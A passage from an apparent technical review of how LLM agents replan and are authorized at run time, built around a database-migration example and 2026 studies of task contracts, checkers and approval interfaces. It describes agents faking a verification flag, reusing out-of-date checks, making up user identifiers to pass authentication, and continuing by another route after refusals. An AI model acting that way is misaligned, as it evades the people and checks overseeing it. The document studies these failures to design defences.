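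In the second environment, STT-Arena, a program marks tasks against a checklist. In 1,110 cases where the user added or dropped subgoals, the fixed rule recomputed an average of 3.05 subgoals, compared with 6.08 when starting again, and every answer was correct. In another 150 cases, a new requirement conflicted with a finished subgoal. The per-node method did much better in these cases than on CostBench and achieved 98.5% of the savings, but it once kept an out-of-date result and gave a wrong answer.

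A smaller test with real tool calls suggests that identifying the surviving results is not enough. When GPT-5 kept the finished work and the full message history, it passed 11% of 120 tasks, no more than when it started over. Replacing the history with a statement of what was done and what remained raised the pass rate to 52%.

Chowdhury built the third environment from 188 artificial cases, in which nodes can share producers and some results need only a patch. The table shows the savings and, in brackets, the number of out-of-date results reused.

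| Model | Per-node | Informed | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

GPT-4o mini's clean record in the per-node column isn't reassuring, because an agent that always started again would also have a clean record. In the informed column, the models had enough information to choose the right labels but still made mistakes. The structured method gives the model much less to do, since a fixed procedure works out the consequences from the recorded dependencies. Its perfect scores therefore depend on those dependencies being recorded correctly.

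Chowdhury acknowledges that the study covers only three models from two companies and the requests came from templates or paraphrases instead of real users. The artificial cases show that the methods can differ, but not how often they would in practice. The models were also fairly old by 2026, so newer ones might do better when handling one node at a time.

The method also fails if a tool has effects that the agent can't undo or if a node has an unrecorded dependency. For missing records, Chowdhury suggests assuming that the node depends on everything. This is safe but makes the agent repeat more work.

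### When a check is out of date

In the database example, suppose the agent runs SNAPSHOT and COMPARE, loses the snapshot, and then runs SNAPSHOT again, followed by LOAD and RETIRE. A plan validator accepts the repair because *verified* is still true. A program that matches steps by name also finds all seven approved links. But COMPARE checked only the lost snapshot, so the agent loads a new one that hasn't been checked.

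The keep rule covers changes to a user's requirements, but the loss of a result can spread through the graph in the same way. If SNAPSHOT's result no longer counts, neither does COMPARE's, so the agent has to compare again.

This rule would be too strict if applied literally. Suppose the snapshot disappears after both COMPARE and LOAD have run. The rule would discard both results, but they should survive because LOAD used the same copy that COMPARE checked. The new database already holds that copy, and nothing needs the snapshot any more.

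A rule for approved links can capture this with two conditions. A link is intact if:

1. the most recent run of its producer supplied what the consumer uses, and
2. every link into the producer is also intact.

The second condition sends the program back through the plan until it reaches START, which has no incoming links. For the repair with a new snapshot but no new comparison, the results are:

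| Link | Intact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1: START → SNAPSHOT | yes | *old-online* was true from the outset |
| 2: SNAPSHOT → COMPARE | no | the latest SNAPSHOT ran after COMPARE |
| 3: SNAPSHOT → LOAD | yes | LOAD used the latest snapshot |
| 4: COMPARE → RETIRE | no | link 2 is broken |
| 5: LOAD → RETIRE | yes | link 3 is intact |
| 6: LOAD → FINISH | yes | link 3 is intact |
| 7: RETIRE → FINISH | no | link 4 is broken |

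If the agent repeats COMPARE, all seven links are intact. If the snapshot disappears only after COMPARE and LOAD have both run, the agent doesn't need a new snapshot, so no link breaks. The whole-plan comparison based on ABTWEAK's definition also rejects the repair with the outdated check, but the link rule identifies which step to repeat.

The rule changes the count of surviving links for repairs 2 and 3:

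| Repair | Links present by name | Links intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1: repeat SNAPSHOT | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 2: FETCH-NIGHTLY | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 3: SET-FLAG | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 4: STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| New snapshot, no new comparison | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Last night's backup now scores far below the faked check, because almost everything in the plan depends on the snapshot. A program should therefore require every link to be intact, rather than a minimum number of them.

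Discarding the right results doesn't ensure that the agent replaces them properly. After the original disk failure, if all steps are weighted equally and the plan only has to reach the goal, Chowdhury's planner would choose repair 4, because it takes two steps and the other repairs take four.

### Plans in ordinary language

A program can apply the link rule only if it has a description of what each step needs and supplies. LOGIV compiles its links from formal action descriptions, but many language-model agents write their plans in ordinary language. A model could translate these plans into PDDL, but it might get the meaning wrong.

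*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety requirements for agents. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL syntax in 96.1% of cases but captured the intended meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A program scored the models' translations by checking whether each was equivalent to a reference answer.

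These figures don't show how often a current model would get a causal link wrong. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because it comes from a single benchmark. The models also had to write PDDL problems, which describe the initial state and the goal, while causal links depend on the preconditions and effects of actions. The gap between syntax and meaning still matters, because a validator can accept an unsafe plan if the description it receives is wrong.

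The review also finds little work on what it calls verified re-planning. When a plan breaks a safety rule, most systems block the action or stop. The one exception replaces single actions, and no system in the review produces a longer replacement that satisfies the rules. LOGIV, which appeared after the review's main search in May 2026, validates longer replacements, but it needs action descriptions written in advance.

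Blocking unsafe actions may not work well on its own. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a safety system stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The study tested only two open-weight models, but a database agent that can't use SET-FLAG might also look for another way to fake the check. A program that rejects a repair should therefore give the agent an acceptable way to continue, such as asking the person.

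### GraSP: links between skills

GraSP, a system that Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, describe, builds a graph without requiring a full PDDL model. It selects reusable skills from a library, and a language model arranges them into a plan. The graph has three kinds of edge:

- A **state edge** means that one step's effect satisfies another's precondition, as in a causal link.
- A **data edge** means that one step's output is another's input.
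- An **order edge** records a preference about which step comes first, and GraSP may change it during a repair.

GraSP may remove a state or data edge only if it can show that the edge is obsolete. This rule would suit approved links, but an edge is only as reliable as the descriptions of preconditions and effects it is based on. Xia and colleagues don't specify how GraSP decides that an effect matches a precondition. Their planning prompt asks the model for each step's expected result but not its preconditions, and these presumably come from the skill library.

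Some links may also be missing until a step fails. In one example, the agent has to heat a potato, but its plan has no step for opening the microwave. Heating fails because the door is closed, and GraSP then inserts the missing step. A person approving the original graph would not have approved a link for the open door, because the graph had none.

GraSP can repair a failed step by correcting its arguments, inserting a missing prerequisite, substituting another skill, changing nearby edges, or skipping the step if the current state already provides what later steps need. For the lost snapshot, inserting a prerequisite can lead to repair 1 or 2. Repair 3 is an allowed substitution because SET-FLAG supplies *verified*, the only effect of COMPARE that RETIRE needs. Repair 4 replaces too much of the plan to be a local repair, but if local repair fails, GraSP may replan the whole task once.

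GraSP would probably also miss the outdated check. If LOAD fails because the snapshot has disappeared, GraSP can insert a new SNAPSHOT before LOAD. It then resets only the affected part of the graph. COMPARE doesn't come after LOAD, so it remains marked as verified.

Programs check that the graph has no cycles, every skill is in the library and the repair stays within a size limit. A language model writes the repair and can also judge from recent observations whether a step achieved its result. If SET-FLAG makes the database show the copy as verified, the model has little basis for rejecting that result.

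Xia and colleagues tested GraSP with eight models on household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and computer commands. GraSP had the highest reward in all 48 combinations of model and test set. It recovered from 84.2% of precondition failures, compared with 61.8% when it replanned the whole task. These figures measure task performance, and the study doesn't report how many of the original edges survived a repair.

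### Do coding agents follow their plans?

Even with reliable links, an agent may not follow its plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four language models. The standard instructions tell it to navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers also removed, added and reordered phases. These plans were not approved or enforced.

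A program assigned each action to a phase by fixed rules. For example, a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit to the application and as validation afterwards. Two researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

The study then calculates three scores. Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur. Plan order compliance (POC) is the largest share whose first occurrences are in the planned order. Plan phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run together. The overall score is

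PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

If each step of the database plan counts as a phase, with COMPARE before LOAD, the repairs get the following scores. The runs include the SNAPSHOT that finished before the failure.

| Repair | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: repeat SNAPSHOT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: FETCH-NIGHTLY | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 3: SET-FLAG | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 4: STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
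| New snapshot, no new comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the four repairs is sensible, but the repair with the outdated check gets a perfect score because only the first occurrence of each phase counts. A coding agent can also get a perfect score by testing a patch, editing the code again and submitting it without another test. All four phases have then occurred in the right order, but the final code is untested.

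Agents often departed from the standard plan. All the models except Devstral-small tended to skip reproducing the bug. When the researchers moved that phase after the patch, Devstral-small often kept to the usual order. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success.

Liu and colleagues caution that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always helpful. Some agents that had got stuck on a faulty test later fixed the bugs by skipping the reproduction phase. This is a good reason to let an agent adapt advice, but an approved check needs stronger protection because an agent that gets stuck could skip that too.

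### Do web agents keep their subgoals?

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, comparing plans in ordinary language with plans in a PDDL-like form. They made the reference plans from subgoals that experts had marked. GPT-5 nano turned these subgoals into sentences, which the researchers then corrected by hand.

In this study, a language model, GPT-5 nano, made the main judgements, deciding whether the plans matched the reference plans, whether the agent had achieved each subgoal and whether it had completed the task. The researchers checked some of these judgements by hand. Simpler measures, such as the number of actions and how many left the page unchanged, don't require a judgement about meaning.

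| Measure | Ordinary language, before replanning | After | PDDL, before replanning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps that match a reference step | 70.6% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Reference steps missing from the agent's plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

Replanning improved task success, but the plans generally became less like the reference plans, so a better success rate can't show that the agent kept the approved subgoals. Some of the drop in similarity may come from the replanning prompt. If the model decides to keep the old plan, it is instructed to list only the remaining steps, so a finished step could count as missing.

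Formal notation alone doesn't make the links reliable. With PDDL, the model first wrote a plan and then described its actions, and the prompt told it to write the descriptions so that every step's preconditions would hold. Links compiled from such descriptions would make the plan look sound even if the website worked differently. A database agent that wrote its own description of SET-FLAG could justify repair 3 in the same way. The descriptions therefore have to be settled before anything goes wrong, for example as part of an approved task contract.

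## Authorizing changes to an agent's subgoals at run time

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) builds a system around a task contract, which is a structured description of what an agent may do. A person approves the contract before the work starts. The agent can plan freely, but a separate program, the checker, must accept every change to the agent's subgoals before the change takes effect. The checker works only from structured records, so the agent's own explanations cannot authorize a change.

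### The task contract

The contract has five main parts:

- **Required conditions** must hold when the agent finishes.
- **Forbidden conditions** must never result from the agent's actions.
- **Resources** are the accounts, servers and files that the agent may use.
- **Obligations** are duties the agent still has to carry out, such as obtaining a review.
- **Permitted action sequences** are all the orders in which the agent may act.

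A language model may draft the contract from a user's request, but the contract takes effect only after the user or a trusted policy service approves the structured version.

Zhu and Wang's main example is an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and route production traffic to that version. The contract forbids routing production traffic to an unreviewed version. Once the agent has selected such a version, routing traffic to it is acceptable if the agent has since recorded a review, but not otherwise.

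The next action is the same in both cases, so a fixed list of allowed actions can't distinguish them. Zhu and Wang prove the general point with two actions, a and b, where either is safe alone but b must not follow a. A checker that uses only the next action and the list must either permit b after a or refuse b even when it is safe. Chowdhury's proof about judging one result at a time has a similar form.

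In the unsafe version of the example, the agent also changes a subgoal. It replaces the original condition for success with "production responds" and leaves out the review. The checker rejects the replacement, so the agent never routes the traffic.

### Evidence for a change of subgoal

The agent's subgoals form a graph in which each has one parent, up to the approved task at the root. A subgoal's record contains its condition for success, its resources and open obligations, and every action sequence the agent might still follow under it. The agent can add a subgoal, replace one, delegate one to another agent, or join several so that their actions can run side by side. For each change it submits evidence, and the checker tests whether:

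1. the evidence belongs to this exact change and the current version of the graph;
2. the subgoal has an active parent within the same task;
3. the parent and the contract still permit every sequence that could follow;
4. none of these sequences reaches a forbidden condition or breaks a condition the agent has to maintain;
5. the subgoal uses no resources beyond its parent's and drops no obligation without proof that the agent has met it;
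6. success in the subgoal, together with the remaining work, means success for the parent;
7. the policy and the relevant facts are the same as when the agent prepared the evidence.

In symbols, the third test is

K′ ⊆ K ∩ t⁻¹L

where K′ is the set of sequences possible after the change, K is the set the parent allows, L is the set the contract permits, and t is the sequence of actions already run. The expression t⁻¹L means everything that may still follow t. A repair therefore has to fit what the agent has already done as well as the contract.

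*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives an example of why joins need their own test. An agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the checker would reject the join because the combined sequence contains two purchases.

Even after a subgoal is accepted, each action that affects the outside world needs separate approval. The checker first confirms that the action may come next and that the evidence is still current. Another program then carries out exactly the action that the checker accepted.

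### The four answers

The checker returns one of four answers:

- **Allow:** the change or action passes every test.
- **Deny:** the checker has found a definite violation.
- **Indeterminate:** the checker can't decide, for example because an observation is missing or there are too many sequences to examine.
- **Reauthorize:** the policy, the facts or the graph has changed, so the evidence is out of date.

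Only "allow" lets the agent proceed. "Reauthorize" can happen without a person, because the checker can accept new evidence under the same contract. Changing the contract requires the person's consent and starts a new execution. Steps from the old execution count only if the new contract explicitly includes them.

When its disk fails, the database agent loses the snapshot, which changes a fact that the plan depends on. All existing evidence lapses, and the agent has to stop until the checker accepts a repair. If the repair fits the contract, the agent can continue without asking anyone.

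### What Zhu and Wang prove

The safety result guarantees that the agent's actions always form a permitted sequence and never cause a forbidden condition, that accepted subgoals stay within the approved resources, and that no unmet obligation disappears. The proof considers an execution one event at a time. An accepted change keeps the agent within permitted sequences, and each action moves one step along a sequence that the checker has already found safe. A change in the outside facts blocks further actions until the checker accepts new evidence.

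The result rests on eight assumptions:

- Every outside effect goes through the checker.
- The action that runs is the action the checker accepted.
- The descriptions of actions and the observations of the world are accurate.
- The recorded sequences cover everything the agent could do.
- The checker applies its tests correctly.
- No relevant change can slip in between the final check and the action.
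- The initial task matches the contract and is safe.
- One person approves one task, with no second authority involved.

These conditions are hard to meet for an agent that runs commands on a real server. If the agent has another way to reach the database, the proof doesn't cover what it does through that route. Other people can also cause a forbidden condition, for example by switching off the old database. The checker can then only stop the agent from acting on outdated evidence.

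Zhu and Wang's other main result is that, under the same assumptions, if every finished subgoal has met its condition and its obligations, and the agent then closes the whole task, the required conditions hold. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish, because it may never find a plan that the checker accepts.

### The 96 test cases

Zhu and Wang built 48 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same contract, starting state and tools, but the agent stays within the contract in one and drifts outside it in the other. In half of the pairs, the form of the task comes from public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. After removing names and other surface details, Zhu and Wang count 25 distinct structures.

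They compared their design with five simpler checks. All six let all 48 harmless cases finish, so the table shows only the 48 cases in which the agent drifted.

| What the check examines | Stopped in time | Not stopped in time | Reached a forbidden condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed actions | 4 | 44 | 33 |
| Actions and resources listed for the subgoal | 9 | 39 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 9 | 39 | 33 |
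| Final state | 4 | 44 | 33 |
| Full action sequences | 37 | 11 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's full set of tests | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The final-state check detected 33 violations, but only after they had happened. Zhu and Wang's design denied 38 changes before the agent took any external action. In five other cases it stopped an action that was out of order, and in the last five it required new evidence.

The most informative comparison is with the checker of full sequences, which let 11 cases through even though it had the permitted sequences, the required and forbidden conditions, the agent's history and its proposed plan. In five of these cases the agent used resources outside its grant, in five it relied on outdated evidence, and in one it joined subgoals without the necessary evidence. None of the 11 reached a forbidden condition. Zhu and Wang had not given the sequence checker the fields it needed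 to detect these violations, and they acknowledge that the comparison shows what each check covers but does not show that their design is better than other monitors.

The perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules on cases written to test them. The cases are structured and finite, and the proposals are scripted, so the study doesn't measure how often a language model would submit a change that the checker could process. The implementation also has fixed limits, including a maximum of 256 possible sequences per subgoal, which six different actions in no fixed order would exceed because they can be arranged in 720 ways. A typical decision took less than a tenth of a millisecond, but going from 4 to 256 sequences made decisions about 140 times slower.

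### The database plan as a contract

The person who approved the database plan could approve this contract with it:

- **Required:** *loaded* and *retired*.
- **Forbidden:** *retired* without *verified*.
- **Resources:** both databases, the snapshot disk and the backup store.
- **Obligation:** verify the copy.
- **Permitted sequences:** those in which verification comes before RETIRE or FORCE-RETIRE.

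Under this contract, the checker denies Repair 4 before STREAM or FORCE-RETIRE runs, because the two steps would leave the old database out of service with *verified* false.

Repair 3 passes unless the contract lists the actions that count as verification. SET-FLAG makes *verified* true, so no forbidden condition arises. In Zhu and Wang's design, an agent can discharge an obligation only with a kind of proof that the contract's trusted catalogue accepts. If the catalogue accepts only a result from COMPARE, SET-FLAG doesn't discharge the obligation. The permitted sequences must also put COMPARE before the retirement step. Otherwise the agent might retire the database and only then discover that it can't close the task.

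*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that, where practical, evidence should come from a system other than the one that took the action. This principle is useful for deciding what to put in the catalogue. For example, a server accepting a request to deploy software doesn't show that the new software is running. A flag that the agent sets itself is similarly weak evidence about the copy.

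The contract must also specify which copy COMPARE checks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests general rules such as "a destructive action needs an approval somewhere earlier", and notes that a more precise rule may have to tie the approval to a particular object and period of time. For the database, COMPARE must likewise check the copy that LOAD uses, so no new copy may arrive between those two steps.

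The table compares the basic contract with two stricter ones. The contract in the last column keeps the rule about COMPARE and also removes the backup store from the resources.

| Repair | Any action may supply *verified* | COMPARE must check the loaded copy | Backup store also off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: repeat SNAPSHOT | allow | allow | allow |
| 2: FETCH-NIGHTLY | allow | allow | deny |
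| 3: SET-FLAG | allow | deny | deny |
| 4: STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | deny | deny | deny |
| New snapshot, no new comparison | allow | deny | deny |

The middle contract protects the check but lets the agent change where the copy comes from. It makes link 4, from COMPARE to RETIRE, a rule, while the links that start at SNAPSHOT may change. The check based on ABTWEAK's definition can't make this distinction, so it sends both repair 2 and repair 3 back to the person. The contract could also accept either of two comparison tools, which would let the agent switch to the other when COMPARE kept timing out.

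Specifying this flexibility takes work. Zhu and Wang's implementation stores complete sequences, including how many times each action occurs. Repair 1 runs SNAPSHOT twice, so the checker allows it only if the author has listed a sequence with two snapshots. An author could permit up to three attempts, but an agent with a faulty disk would have to ask for help after the third. The person also has to understand the contract, which is longer and more technical than the four-step plan.

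### When the check fails or cannot decide

After a "deny" decision, the agent can look for another repair that fits the contract. It should ask the person if it finds none, or if the only one it finds would use an unreasonable amount of resources. Looking for alternatives is risky without a contract. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant refused several permission requests, then saw the agent continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. With a contract, the checker applies the same limits to every new attempt.

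"Indeterminate" should also stop the agent, but the right response depends on what is missing. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give separate responses for several situations. In the database example, they might work as follows:

- **Require evidence:** the checker can't tell which snapshot COMPARE read, so the agent has to supply the record.
- **Pause:** the server with the checksums is temporarily offline, so the agent waits.
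- **Escalate:** the checksums are gone for good, so the person has to decide whether to accept another kind of check.
- **Deny:** the agent proposes something that nobody may authorize, such as deleting records that the company must keep by law.

Only the third case needs a decision from the person. An agent that asked about all four would interrupt the person more often and teach them to approve requests without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a deliberate choice.

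### When an approval lapses

Pang and colleagues are the strictest about timing. As in EffectMatch, the system for controlling database changes, an approval covers one exact version and works only once, so even repair 1 would need a new approval. The same rule applies to test results, so an agent could not use a comparison of an old snapshot as evidence about a new snapshot.

Pang and colleagues describe how their company, MewDesign, uses these rules for software development. Five proposed code changes reached the stage where a person approves an exact version for testing. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. In one episode, a new edit cancelled both the approval and the earlier test results. This shows that the process can work in one company, but they had no comparison group and don't claim that it makes development safer or faster.

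Bhadane and colleagues tie an approval to the facts and rules it was based on. In their example, an agent may approve insurance payments below $5,000 without senior review. It approves $4,800, but a revised estimate of $7,200 arrives before the payment goes out. The approval lapses because it depended on the amount. An unrelated event would not have affected it. Even if the amount later returned to $4,800, the agent would need a new decision.

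For the database, this means a new file appearing where the lost snapshot used to be wouldn't revive an earlier decision to load it. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. Their system held 14 of the actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The baseline was designed never to recheck approvals, so it could not have caught any of the invalid ones.

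*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also suggests reusing an approval while its conditions hold. Several tool calls may carry out one decision the user has already made, so the agent can group them into a single request with clear limits. It then needs to ask only about extra permissions or an ambiguity that affects whether it may act. The proposal is untested in that paper. A task contract is one way to set the limits. Repair 1 would go ahead under the original approval, while a repair that needed a new resource or a different kind of verification would need the user's approval.

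### What to show the person

A request for re-approval should cover less than the whole plan. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a design for customer-service agents in which the agent first asks only for the information that the pending action needs. The user's answer doesn't count as permission. A separate program then describes the exact action and its consequences, and the user's confirmation covers one execution. If the action or its consequences change, the user has to confirm again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* says the request should also explain what extra access it would give and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

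Suppose the checksums are gone and the agent proposes repair 3. To make its request useful, the agent would explain that COMPARE can't run, that SET-FLAG doesn't read the copy, and that approval would let it retire the old database without a check. It could also offer to leave the old database online as an alternative. If the agent asked only for permission to run SET-FLAG, its request would be accurate but wouldn't help the person decide.

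*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, hypothesizes that people decide better when a request previews an action's effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related idea. In its example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

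The Cumulative Consent Ledger interface shows the user's original restriction, the exact pending action and a statement of its combined consequence, with links to the recorded events behind that statement. For a database agent with an outdated check, the statement might read: "RETIRE will take the old database out of service. COMPARE checked the first snapshot, but LOAD used the second."

Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, which gave 960 decisions.

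| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original restriction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of arranging that information around the consequence is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this arrangement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, which is probably far more than a real approver would see, so real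 approvers may pay less attention than the participants did.

The program behind the interface can also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on two small language models, blocking reduced the runs with unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also stopped a few harmless tasks. When the program had only partial records of what the agent had done and blocked every case it couldn't decide, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to the reviewer instead and stating clearly what evidence is missing.

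When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with the new interface and 7 of 30 with the log. The outdated comparison is this kind of case, because the person has to connect the lost snapshot, the earlier check and the later load. Hossain and colleagues suggest a compact diagram or a step-by-step explanation for such cases but haven't tested either.
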